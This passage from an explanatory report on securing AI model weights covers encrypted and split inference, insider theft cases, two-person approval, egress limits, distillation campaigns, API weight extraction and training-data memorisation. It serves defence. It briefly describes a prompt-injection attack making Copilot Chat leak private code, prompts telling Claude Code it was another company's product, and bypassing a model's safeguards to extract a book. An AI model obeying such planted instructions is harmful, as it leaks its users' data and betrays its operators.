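SLIP (2024) applies the idea to language models by splitting each table of weights in two. A secure machine keeps the small part that contributes most to the result, and a cheap, exposed machine does most of the calculation with the rest. The two machines exchange intermediate results for every token. SLIP claims to prove that an attacker cannot use this exchange to infer the hidden part.

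The exchange needs that protection because hidden weights are easy to recover from a layer's inputs and outputs. Suppose a hidden layer has two weights. If the inputs (1, 1) give 1 and the inputs (2, 1) give 4, the first weight must be 3 and the second −2. A layer with 4,096 inputs needs about 4,096 independent observations, which a few pages of text could supply. Schemes therefore disguise the numbers that leave the secure hardware, but Das and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that recovered weights from systems that only shuffle those numbers.

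A proof about the exchange also leaves open whether the thief can rebuild the hidden part by retraining the exposed part. This matters more when a scheme exposes more of the model. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) puts the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, inside a TEE and runs everything else on ordinary GPUs. This added 29% to the running time of a 7-billion-parameter model and 38% to that of an 8-billion-parameter one. The embedding layer holds about 1.9% of the smaller model's weights, so whoever controls the GPUs can read the other 98% or so.

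*SecureInfer* (2025) also keeps sensitive parts of a model in a TEE on the main processor, and takes about twice as long as using a GPU alone. Running the entire model in a TEE on recent Nvidia hardware slows it by only a few percent, so there is much less reason to split it.

### Removing the strongest patterns

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect a model on a user's phone. Any table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. For example, the column (2, 1) and the row (3, 1) give a table with the rows (6, 2) and (3, 1). A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, sorts these patterns from strongest to weakest.

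LoREnc removes the four strongest patterns from each table of weights it protects. It adds them to an adapter, a small file that specialises the model for one task, and then withholds part of the adapter as a key. An authorised phone keeps the key in secure hardware and adds the pieces together as the model runs.

Without the key, GPT-2 repeated the same characters, and Llama 3 became almost useless at predicting ordinary text. With the key, both models performed as well as before. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, the scheme added 0.2% to the number of weights and about 0.2% to the running time measured on a phone.

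Ahn and colleagues assume the attacker has every file except the key. They exclude stolen keys and physical side channels, and say their method offers practical resistance, not cryptographic security. An authorised user who reads the key while the phone is using it can add up the pieces to obtain the adapted model.

The LoREnc paper also tested whether a thief could repair the model by fine-tuning it, and compared LoREnc with NNSplitter, an earlier scheme that protects a model by altering a few weights (2,295 in this case). The scores measure how well generated images match their captions. The original model scored 0.267.

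| Scheme | Before the attack | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 0.187 | 0.240 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.251 |
| LoREnc | 0.118 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.211 | 0.231 |

An attacker could undo NNSplitter completely with 1,000 images. LoREnc held up better, but the attacker still recovered about three-quarters of the lost score in a single pass through 100,000 images. The missing patterns amount to roughly 0.2% of the model's size, so a thief who knows the scheme could focus on relearning those.

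Removing more patterns makes the model harder to repair but slower to run on the phone. With 64 patterns removed, the same attack recovered about 40% of the lost score, and running time rose by 28%. Removing four patterns was also too few to disable Sana, a compact image model, which still generated recognisable dogs and aeroplanes without the key.

### Shuffling the weights in memory

*CloakLM* instead leaves every weight in place but disguises its location. It assumes an attacker who can read raw GPU memory or intercept data on its way to the GPU, but does not control the server's software, which keeps track of where each weight is. AI software normally stores each layer in one long block, which makes a copy of the memory easy to interpret.

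CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order, scatters their 2-megabyte pages around the GPU's memory, and fills the connection to the GPU with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying through it. In tests, an attacker rebuilt 11 gigabytes of an unprotected Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the same method could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

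Protected models with up to 30 billion parameters ran at normal speed, though loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. The tests of intercepted traffic used a simulation and a small image classifier, because the real attack needs special hardware.

The stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy", which is a fair description. The test attacker tried different orders of memory blocks until the model gave a known answer. A better attacker might work out the order by matching pages with similar statistics, or by comparing the pages with any public model the developer started from. The stolen pages are in plaintext, so a thief can keep them and work on the order for years.

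### Giving each operator some of the layers

A developer could also divide the model by layers, so that one company runs the first twenty, another runs the next twenty, and so on, each passing its results to the next. This adds little overhead beyond the network delay. In a model that is 8,192 numbers wide, with 16 bits per number, each company sends the next only 16 kilobytes per token.

Each operator holds only some of the model's layers, but it holds them in plaintext. A thief who breaks into every operator's systems gets the whole model, and so do the operators if they all collude. The operators on either side of a third see all of its layers' inputs and outputs, and together they could use these to train a replacement for those layers. Splitting the model this way may stop one dishonest operator from taking a working model, but the protection is much weaker than that of MPC, where a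 single server's share reveals nothing.

### Why a broken model is weak evidence

Researchers often support these schemes by showing that, without the key, the model's accuracy falls to the level of guessing. This test only measures how well a stolen model works before a careful thief repairs it, and even a total loss of accuracy may be easy to repair. Rowhammer attacks showed that flipping one bit can ruin a model, and flipping it back restores it.

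A thief can repair a damaged model gradually, because nearly correct weights give nearly correct answers and training works by building on small improvements. Ciphertext can't be recovered this way, because a guess that gets 255 of the 256 bits of an AES key right produces noise, just as a completely wrong guess does, and the thief can't tell that it was close.

Unlike testing, which covers only the attacks that researchers tried, a cryptographic proof also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it shows that any successful attacker could solve a problem that experts believe is infeasible. Proofs depend on assumptions, such as that lattice problems are hard, that servers do not collude and that the software has no mistakes, but a developer can see what those assumptions are.

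*OML*, by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, describes the ideal as a model that anyone can download but that works properly only on inputs its owner has approved. The more modest first version trains secret questions and answers into each customer's copy, so that inspectors can recognise a customer who uses the model without permission and take that customer's deposit. This may deter paying customers, but not thieves, who have not put down a deposit.

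### The methods compared

| Method | Keeps the weights from | Basis for the claim | Cost | Largest language model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of prompts | The user, not the server | Proof | 22 s for one pass on eight GPUs | 8 billion |
| Homomorphic encryption of weights | The server | Proof | Much higher than for prompts alone | Only a small final component |
| Two-party MPC | The customer | Proof, if both follow the protocol | 38 s and 19 GB per pass, plus 419 GB of keys | 13 billion |
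| Three-server MPC with split weights | Any single server | Proof, if the servers do not collude | 164 s and 2.1 GB per token | 7 billion |
| One layer in a TEE | Part of the model only, from whoever controls the GPU | Trust in the TEE | 29–38% more time | 8 billion |
| LoREnc | A user without the key | Tests | Under 1% with four patterns removed | 8 billion |
| CloakLM | Someone who reads raw GPU memory | Tests | Slower loading; normal speed afterwards | 30 billion |

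TEEs are therefore the remaining option for protecting a frontier model while it runs. Chrapek and colleagues called them "the only pragmatic solution" in 2025, and that still looks right despite the physical attacks since then. The low-overhead schemes could be worth adding, since CloakLM also works on chips without a TEE, but they can only be counted on to delay an attacker.

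## What can an insider with legitimate access still take?

An insider can take anything the company's systems decrypt for their work. That usually includes many documents and some training data. Weights are harder to steal because the files are enormous and few people need readable copies. The best-documented insider theft in the AI industry involved documents, and most controls that protect weights would not have prevented it.

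Encryption doesn't stop an insider with legitimate access, because the key service releases the data key to an authorised researcher whether he plans to test the model or sell it. The service also cannot monitor what he does with the plaintext afterwards.

### Two thousand pages from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

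The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While copying them, Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he then began founding his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google had data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network. When prosecutors first charged Ding in 2024, they alleged that he got past this software by copying text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Such software often recognises a file by its label or fingerprint, which a new PDF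 lacks. Prosecutors also alleged that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, so that he seemed to be at work in the United States while he was in China.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's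 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The ruling described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That should worry security teams, because he still kept copying documents for almost a year at a company as technically capable as Google. Encrypting the documents would not have helped, since his job entitled him to read them.

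The case is much weaker evidence about weights, which do not appear in the Justice Department's description of what Ding took. Two thousand pages of PDFs might come to 200 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of a 2-terabyte weight file, which would be far too large to paste into a notes app. It is also unclear how much harm the theft did. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

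### The recorder in the conference room

An insider may not need files. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in one of its San Francisco conference rooms. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer nine days later. Prosecutors have charged him only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Leavy (2026), in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, puts the price of the device at $14 and the maximum sentence at five years.

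The evidence in the complaint is mostly video, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says that camera filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI fired him and says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

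Prosecutors later alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit the engineer, a Saudi citizen, for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that he had a one-way ticket there for a flight three days after his arrest. On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether he was guilty, and prosecutors have said he could face more serious charges.

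If the allegations are true, the recorder would have captured spoken know-how, which encrypting files could not have prevented. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, the engineer also allegedly asked a chatbot how to encrypt the recorder's memory card. Encrypting the card would have kept OpenAI from accessing the recordings.

### Checking who joins, and who changes later

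Ding began copying documents three years after Google hired him, when the Chinese start-up was courting him, so even a perfect background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing. Other insiders may apply for a job to steal. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its November 2026 stock-market listing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

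Anthropic is describing something that has already happened, whereas companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic did not say whether any of these applicants got a job.

A background check confirms that the person named on an application has the claimed history, so an applicant who has borrowed a real engineer's identity passes. The employer also has to confirm that the person who starts work is the one who was interviewed and the one on the passport. This is easiest in person, before the new employee receives a laptop. Later checks cover changes such as sudden debts, an undisclosed second job or threats against relatives.

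The Financial Times described several companies' defences in November 2026, relying on a person familiar with each company's plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises its report:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, blocks off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones.
- Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.
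- Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other employees, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Walls and turnstiles make it harder to plant a recorder or overhear a conversation, but they don't protect against an employee who is allowed inside and has a readable file on his screen.

### Contractors who handle training data

Contractors who write or grade training examples are insiders too, usually with weaker ties to the developer than its employees have. The developer can limit how much each contractor sees. A contractor who grades 50 examples a day from a collection of 100,000 would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to photograph them all. The developer can also give each contractor a few unique, invented examples. If one of these turns up elsewhere, the developer knows whose batch leaked.

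The supplier that employs the contractors is a bigger risk, because it may store the whole collection. Attackers breached one such supplier, Mercor, through its software, so limits on individual contractors would not have helped. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the data on its own servers and letting contractors work there through a browser. It can also require the supplier to delete each batch on delivery, though it has to trust the supplier to do so.

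### Fewer people with a readable copy

The simplest control is to let fewer people reach the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. Cutting the number of people with access from 1,000 to 50 lowers the chance that at least one steals them that year from about 9.5% to 0.5%. Keeping fewer copies also helps, because each forgotten checkpoint has its own list of people who can open it. AI agents now have much the same access as employees, so a company has to count their accounts too.

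Most researchers need to use a model but don't need a copy of its file. A company can let them submit prompts or tests through an interface to guarded servers, which run them and return only the results. Two details determine whether this protects the weights.

The first thing an insider can take is what the interface returns. Text and test scores reveal little about individual weights. But researchers who study how models work often want the numbers that pass between layers, and enough of those numbers would reveal the weights. The interface can return summaries instead, or limit how many raw values each person receives. Some research will need more than that, and a few people will have to do that research on the guarded servers.

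The risk also depends on whose code runs next to the weights. If researchers can submit any program, one of them can submit a program that copies the weights file into its output. The company then has to review programs before running them or cap the size of their output, since a test that should produce a page of scores doesn't need to return a gigabyte.

Server administrators can read the weights in memory without asking for a key. Companies therefore try to separate roles so that key managers cannot log in to the servers and server administrators cannot change the key policy. Administrators also stop logging in directly and instead make changes through code that a colleague has reviewed. Protected hardware can enforce the use of reviewed code through attestation.

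### Requiring two people

With two-person approval, no employee can export weights, change a key policy or log in to a guarded server alone. In a good design it works like this:

1. An employee submits a request that names the file, the destination and the reason.
2. Software chooses a second person who is qualified to judge it.
3. That person checks the request and signs it with a personal hardware key.
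4. The system carries out exactly the signed request, and only within a short period.
5. It records both names in a log that neither of them can edit.

Step 4 stops the employee from changing the destination after getting approval, which would be possible if the signature covered only "export checkpoint". Step 2 matters because some approvers are less careful than others. Suppose one of 20 approvers signs everything without reading it. An employee who can choose the approver will go to that person every time. If the software chooses at random, the employee has a 5% chance of getting that person on each request, and any approver who refuses learns of the attempt.

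An approver who sees 50 requests a day, all of them legitimate, will soon stop reading them, so the two-person rule works best for rare and dangerous actions. An administrator who can edit the approval software alone can remove the need for a second signature, so changes to that software also need two people. Splitting a key into threshold shares enforces the same rule mathematically.

Two people can still conspire, and a skilled liar can persuade an honest colleague to sign. People do favours for co-workers without asking many questions. Ding's colleague allegedly scanned a badge for him, and prosecutors did not say what the colleague knew.

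### Logs that someone reads

Logs reveal what the other controls miss only if someone compares them. In Ding's case, a badge scan in California would have conflicted with a laptop connection from China on the same day, and an alert for that conflict is easy to write. His alleged uploads are harder to spot, because engineers at a cloud company upload files to the cloud all day. A count of documents sent to a personal account over several months might have revealed them even if daily totals did not.

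The logs have to go to a system that the people recorded in them cannot change. This applies especially to administrators, who could otherwise delete the evidence.

### Limiting what leaves the building

Model weights take longer to steal than most secrets because the files are so large. Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding its weights to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. The table applies this arithmetic to other things an insider might take, assuming that the thief can use the whole connection.

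| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | Instantly | Instantly |
| 2,000 pages of documents | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| A sample of training data | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| A trillion weights, cut to 1 bit each | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| The same weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 4.6 days |
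| The same weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| The same weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

The limit gives the company time to detect a theft. If the security team notices a transfer of the 16-bit weights on the fifth day, the thief has only about 27% of the model. A partial copy of training data is more useful than a partial copy of a model, since 10 gigabytes of text is well over a billion words. The limit hardly slows the theft of documents and doesn't protect keys.

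Several things weaken it:

- **Compression.** Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the time to a quarter, often with little loss of quality. Cutting to 1 bit usually does serious damage, but a thief may accept a worse model or repair it by retraining.
- **Other routes.** The limit has to cover all connections together. Ten routes with a limit of 10 megabits each give a thief 100 megabits.
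- **Exceptions.** Companies routinely copy weights to new data centres at full speed. An insider who can add a destination to that system avoids the limit altogether, which is a good reason to require two people for such changes.
- **Portable drives.** A pocket-sized drive that writes a gigabyte per second can hold 2 terabytes after 33 minutes. Companies can disable the ports, lock the racks and search people on the way out.

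Genuine traffic also limits how low the company can set the cap. Suppose each server produces 10,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token. That is only 0.32 megabits per second, so the company can set a strict limit on each server without blocking genuine answers. But a service with 1,000 servers would send out about 3.5 terabytes of answers a day, which is more than a whole 2-terabyte weight file. An insider who could disguise weights as answers and use 1% of that traffic would copy out the file in about 58 days. The company can make this harder by comparing the bytes that leave each server with the number of tokens its model produced, and by watching for customers who receive unusually large amounts of data.

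The device that enforces the limit should be outside the servers, under a different team's control. Otherwise an administrator who can read the weights can also raise the limit.

### What these controls cost

The first drawback is lost research time. Suppose 200 researchers each make two requests a day that need approval, and each request takes a colleague ten minutes to check. The checks take 67 hours a day, the work of about eight full-time employees, not counting the time researchers spend waiting. Interfaces also slow research, because an engineer who cannot look at a model directly takes longer to find out why it failed. A company under competitive pressure will be tempted to grant exceptions, and each exception gives someone a readable copy again.

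Monitoring also reduces employees' privacy. To notice a case like Ding's, a company has to track what employees copy, where they upload it and when they enter the building. The same records can reveal who is looking for another job, organising a union or talking to a journalist or regulator about safety. A company can reduce the harm by recording access to weights in detail but keeping few records of ordinary messages. It can also require two people to open an employee's records, as it does for the weights.

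Most of the people a monitoring system flags will be innocent. Suppose two of a company's 3,000 employees are thieves, and its system catches both but also flags 1% of everyone else each year. It flags about 32 people, and 30 of them have done nothing wrong. If the company treats a flag as proof, employees will learn to hide mistakes and avoid unusual work. They may also stop reporting colleagues, which would remove one of the better ways of finding a thief.

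Suspicion by nationality makes this worse. Both prominent cases involve foreign citizens, and the Justice Department identified Ding as a "Chinese National" in the headline announcing his arrest. The court later found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government. A company that reacts by watching everyone from one country would protect itself poorly even if those employees were more likely to steal. If 300 of its 3,000 employees came from that country and were ten times as likely to steal as the others (1 in 300 instead of 1 in 3,000), the company would on average find one thief among the 300 and miss 0.9 among the other 2,700. It would overlook almost half the thieves while treating 299 honest people as suspects.

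If AI companies in the United States scrutinised employees by nationality, some researchers born abroad would leave, and the companies depend heavily on them. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is working for a foreign state, since a recruiter can approach anyone and lie about the employer. Access is a better basis for scrutiny. If 50 of a company's 3,000 employees can open the weights, those 50 should expect close monitoring regardless of nationality, and the other 2,950 need much less.

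## What can be copied without reaching the files?

Anyone who can use a model can copy some of its abilities. A competitor can collect the model's answers and train another model to give similar ones. US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Paying customers have also recovered a small part of some models' weights, and passages of training data, through the interface they use. Encrypting the files, however well, can't prevent this copying, because a service has to send its customers readable answers. Encryption also doesn't protect employees' know-how.

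### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Copying someone else's model works the same way:

1. The copier collects a large number of prompts in an area it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher through the paid interface and stores the answers.
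3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running each program and keeping those that work.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token.

The student's weights end up different from the teacher's, and the student learns only what the prompts covered. It learns more from answers that include the teacher's reasoning than from final answers alone, so companies often hide a model's full reasoning from customers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers at Xint found in how OpenAI's systems condense long conversations. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

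A billion tokens of a model's answers take up about 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth the size of a 2-terabyte weight file. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $10,000. A limit on outgoing traffic would not catch this copying, because the traffic consists of genuine answers to paying customers.

### The September 2026 warning

The most detailed public accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

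According to the agencies, the companies got round geographic restrictions through cloud providers, services that hide users' identities, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions that their employers had bought in bulk. When a US company blocked one route, software switched to another. MiniMax allegedly put instructions in its prompts telling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

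China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation, saying that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that K3 came out only about two weeks after Fable, and joked that this would be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language report *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The timing makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have used them in a final round of fine-tuning, which can take days.

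Some details in the advisory are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied, although OpenAI gives its weights away. These discrepancies don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on every detail.

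### How much does distillation transfer?

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". Outside researchers were more sceptical about K3 in July. They saw a lack of evidence for distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Kratsios had made a narrower claim in an April memo, after OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation earlier in the year (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, he wrote that distilled models could appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks. A student model trained on answers to test-like questions could do well on those tests and worse on other tasks.

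DeepSeek's training cost is also disputed. The agencies say its published figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A company that spends that much is probably doing a lot of its own development.

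DeepSeek says its V4 model trails the frontier by about three to six months, according to Lawfare. That lag could come from copying rivals or from having fewer chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead", which would be true if a student model only imitated one teacher model. But a developer can combine the strengths of several teachers and then improve the student by reinforcement learning.

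To measure how much distillation contributed, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers. Only the accused companies have the material to do that.

### Recovering weights through the interface

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing any of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only the ordinary interface to recover weights from models that OpenAI was selling. They did this with OpenAI's permission.

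One attack targets a language model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the state is just two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens, which score a, b and 2a + b. Whatever the prompt, the third score is twice the first plus the second. Someone who compares the scores for several prompts can therefore see that only two of the three are independent, which reveals that the model's width is two. The rule that links the scores reveals the weights of the last layer.

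The attacker can recover the layer only up to a change of coordinates, because the scores would be identical if the model stored 2a instead of a and halved the matching weights.

Real models have thousands of numbers in the state and tens of thousands of tokens, but the principle is the same. Once an attacker has tried as many prompts as there are numbers in the state, each new set of scores is a combination of earlier ones.

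OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four tokens at a time to put them in the top five, compared them with the remaining token, and repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary.

| Model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|
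| OpenAI ada | $1 | $4 |
| OpenAI babbage | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions | $200 and $800 | $2,000 and $8,000 (estimates; not attempted) |

The layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, one of the open models used to check the method, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4% of the total.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which made the attack harder or more expensive. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that OpenAI's interface still leaked scores that year. A customer could find any token's probability by gradually raising its score until the model chose it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that many leading services still return scores for the 20 most likely tokens. Its tests show that these scores can reveal information from inside the model that a provider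 might expect to stay hidden.

Nobody is publicly known to have extended the attack to a second layer of a production model. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that more queries would not be enough. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table below the last layer could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used them. This would matter little to a thief, since any table that gives the same outputs is just as useful. The harder problem is finding such a table through the model's non-linear steps. Khilar leaves open what is possible with realistic models.

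### Training data inside the weights

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to each next token in its training text. If a passage appears many times, the model may learn it word for word. A thief who steals the weights can then recover that passage, however well the dataset is encrypted. Destroying the encryption key when the dataset's licence expires does not remove the passage from the model.

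A thief who has the weights can calculate exactly how likely the model is to reproduce a passage by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, the model produces the whole passage 61% of the time, compared with 0.5% of the time if each has a probability of 90%.

A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used this method on open-weight models in 2025. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B short extracts from the first Harry Potter book and calculated the chance that it would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly. For about 42% of the book, the chance was above 50%. The model had memorised far less of most other books.

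Ahmed Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues showed in January 2026 that books can also be extracted from commercial services. They got nearly all of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% of it from GPT-4.1.

These are extreme cases, because the internet contains many copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it. A model can't memorise most of its training data, because it is much smaller than the data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text, and the 70-billion-parameter version takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A private document that appears once is much harder to recover, and a thief who has never seen it may not recognise it in the model's output. But a developer can't assume that any particular document is safe, especially if staff have copied it into several collections.

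Removing duplicates before training reduces the risk. Katherine Lee and colleagues at Google found in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. Deduplication must also catch near-copies, such as the same contract with a different date.

### Know-how

A competitor may want a developer's training methods more than the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such methods algorithmic insights. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which they cite, estimates that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that obtained a year's worth of insights would need about a third as much computing power for the same result. It would still need the chips, data and engineers to use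 those insights.

Their report, published in July 2026, lists 44 ways to steal insights, compared with 38 in RAND's earlier list for weights. The six additions are:

- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it;
- reading over someone's shoulder;
- learning from former employees;
- drawing secrets out of people in friendly conversation;
- planting training data that makes a model leak secrets later.

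Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a company cannot secure an insight the way it secures a weight file. One training method may exist in code, in a design document and in several people's memories, and each can leak separately. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Workshop participants told RAND that an overheard phone call could have given away the central idea of the transformer.

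Competitors can also gain some insights from products. RAND gives the example of the reasoning model, an idea they could notice in a product and try to reproduce. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, so protecting the weights helps protect that know-how.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets between teams so that few people know all of them. AI tools can undermine it. In 2025 researchers showed that attackers could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, leak code and passwords from private projects. A company's own assistant, if it has access to every team's code, could inadvertently suggest one team's method to another.

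The list relies heavily on the judgement of 20 specialists. They agreed that compartments and personnel security were important but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity. They rated several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, as open even to amateurs.

### Defences at the interface

Someone can copy a model through its interface without access to the stored files, so the interface needs its own controls even when the files are encrypted. The files still need encryption because a thief who has the weights can query a private copy without limits, accounts or filters.

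Rate limits on the interface work only if the company can tell which accounts belong to the same customer. If each account can receive a million tokens a day, copying a billion takes 1,000 days with one account but one day with 1,000 accounts. According to ASIS, a US House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls.

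The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to share information, because each may see only a small part of a campaign.

The agencies' third recommendation, to subtly alter the answers sent to suspected copiers, is riskier. As with staff monitoring, most of the customers flagged could be innocent, and the innocent ones would get deliberately worse answers without knowing it. The agencies say the Chinese companies already check answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

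| Defence | What it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Copying a lot through one account | Using many accounts |
| Account checks | Access by banned or anonymous customers | Resellers and borrowed identities |
| Hiding the model's reasoning | Distilling its problem-solving | The final answers still teach the student |
| Hiding token scores, or adding noise to them | Recovering the last layer | Less useful to honest developers; in Khilar's toy model, noise did not hide the width |
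| Detection shared between companies | Large campaigns spread over several services | False alarms; slow, careful copying |
| Deduplication | Recovering training data word for word | No effect on distillation |
| Compartmentalisation | Learning all of a company's methods from one person or document | Slower research |

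## Would these measures stop a nation-state?

These measures would probably not stop one of the most capable states if it made stealing a particular model a top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet build a system able to resist such an operation, and Anthropic cited that judgement in 2026 when it loosened its commitments. Good defences can still make a theft slower, more expensive and easier to notice, and they may stop the more routine operations that states run in much larger numbers. A state rarely needs to break the encryption, because it can use a software flaw that nobody else knows about, tamper with equipment, or recruit someone who already has access.

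### Five levels of defence

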